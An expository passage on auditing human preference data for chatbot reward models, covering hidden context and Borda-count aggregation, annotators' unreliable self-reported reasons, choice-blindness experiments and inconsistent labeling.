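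More detailed judgments reduce the number of sets of principles that fit. If annotators also judged single steps, the two chatbot rewards would make different predictions. The first scores asking a question the same as doing nothing, while the second predicts that people would favor asking about 61% of the time. Comparing an email that got a reply with one that didn't would separate the two email rewards. Skalse and colleagues also recommend combining kinds of data that have different gaps and collecting data from several environments. An auditor without such data can at least explain score differences between replies to the same prompt instead of the scores themselves.

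### When annotators want different things

Suppose reply A answers a question directly, reply B adds one caveat, and reply C is mostly warnings. 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.2 |

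A single reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks B first. It gives A only about a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of the annotators prefer A. The principle "Prefer an answer with one caveat" would then describe the reward model accurately but not most of the annotators.

The model puts reply B first because everyone prefers it to reply C. If developers had never shown anyone C, the model would have put A first. The extracted principle therefore depends on which other replies the chatbots happened to write.

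Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result about "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was, what instructions they had, or what mood they were in. With evenly sampled pairs and unlimited data, the fitted model ranks replies by their average chance of beating the others, which matches a voting rule called the Borda count.

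People can manipulate a Borda count by voting dishonestly. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win. Annotators who understood this would have a reason to misreport their preferences, and a method that extracted principles from their labels would find a preference for warnings that none of them had.

The choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes each of the well-off 80% worse off by one point. If it makes each of the other 20% better off by 10 points, the average gain is 1.2 points. If it makes them better off by only 1 point, the average loss is 0.6. In both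 cases, 80% of the labels are against the information, so the extracted principle is the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, however many there are.

Their own method can at least detect hidden context. It gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one, and estimates how much of the variation in scores depends on the reply itself. On HH-RLHF, the estimate was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the two mixed together. Another version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets, so the drop when the labels are mixed is more informative than the individual values.

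An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around safety training. One version of the new method cut this to 13.4% by giving each reply a score near the bottom of its range, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A range of scores is therefore useful in training, but it doesn't reveal what the conflicting groups want.

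To do that, developers need to record who labeled each pair and under what instructions, and have the same people label several related pairs. In the example, asking each person to compare all three replies would reveal the two rankings. Researchers could then write a constitution for each group, as Findeis and colleagues did with PRISM. To measure how much people care, researchers need ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary regression on ratings recovers the average benefit, but only if an 8 from one person means the same as an 8 from another.

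### Asking annotators for their reasons

Asking people why they chose a reply may not reveal their actual reasons. In a study described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

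In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of them meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, people who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, these cues raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead mentioning things like their mother using Tide.

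Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for reasons usually give whatever seems a plausible cause. If so, the reasons they give will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. An annotator who rejects an answer for an obvious factual error can probably say so, but one swayed by length or confident wording may sincerely believe they chose the more accurate answer. Auditors most want to find influences of this second kind.

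This evidence is limited because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, although they admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were often wrong too. Critics have argued that people have more access to their reasons than these studies suggest, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistics.

Wu's experiment is closer to the work of labeling chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited online chose between pairs of replies and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown a false reply that called Lucifer a planet, presented as their choice, and praised its "specific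 and accurate information".

Some explanations described the reply the person had actually chosen, so not all of them were invented. The page didn't show the two replies side by side, so forgetting may explain part of the result. But annotators' written reasons often come from this kind of form.

Some choices may have no stable reason behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot or answer without having one. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But if inconsistent annotators tend to hold different views from the rest, removing them changes whose preferences count as well as reducing noise.

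Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators the same item again in a later session, with different wording, or in a different order. Repeated answers from the same person are also the only way to tell whether a 60% to 40% split comes from two groups with firm opinions or from one group of people who all lean slightly toward A. But consistency tests won't detect that two people are judging different things if one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

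*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read each pair of responses and which reasons they selected for their choices. Annotators who disagreed with others were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. The link between selecting the same reason and agreeing on the choice fell just short of statistical significance. Reading behavior may therefore identify doubtful labels, but it doesn't show what caused them.

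Nisbett and Wilson found what caused people's behavior by changing one thing and comparing what people did. Researchers could do the same by showing a padded version of a reply to randomly chosen annotators and the original to the rest. If annotators choose the padded version more often, length or something that came with the padding affected their choices, whatever reasons they give.
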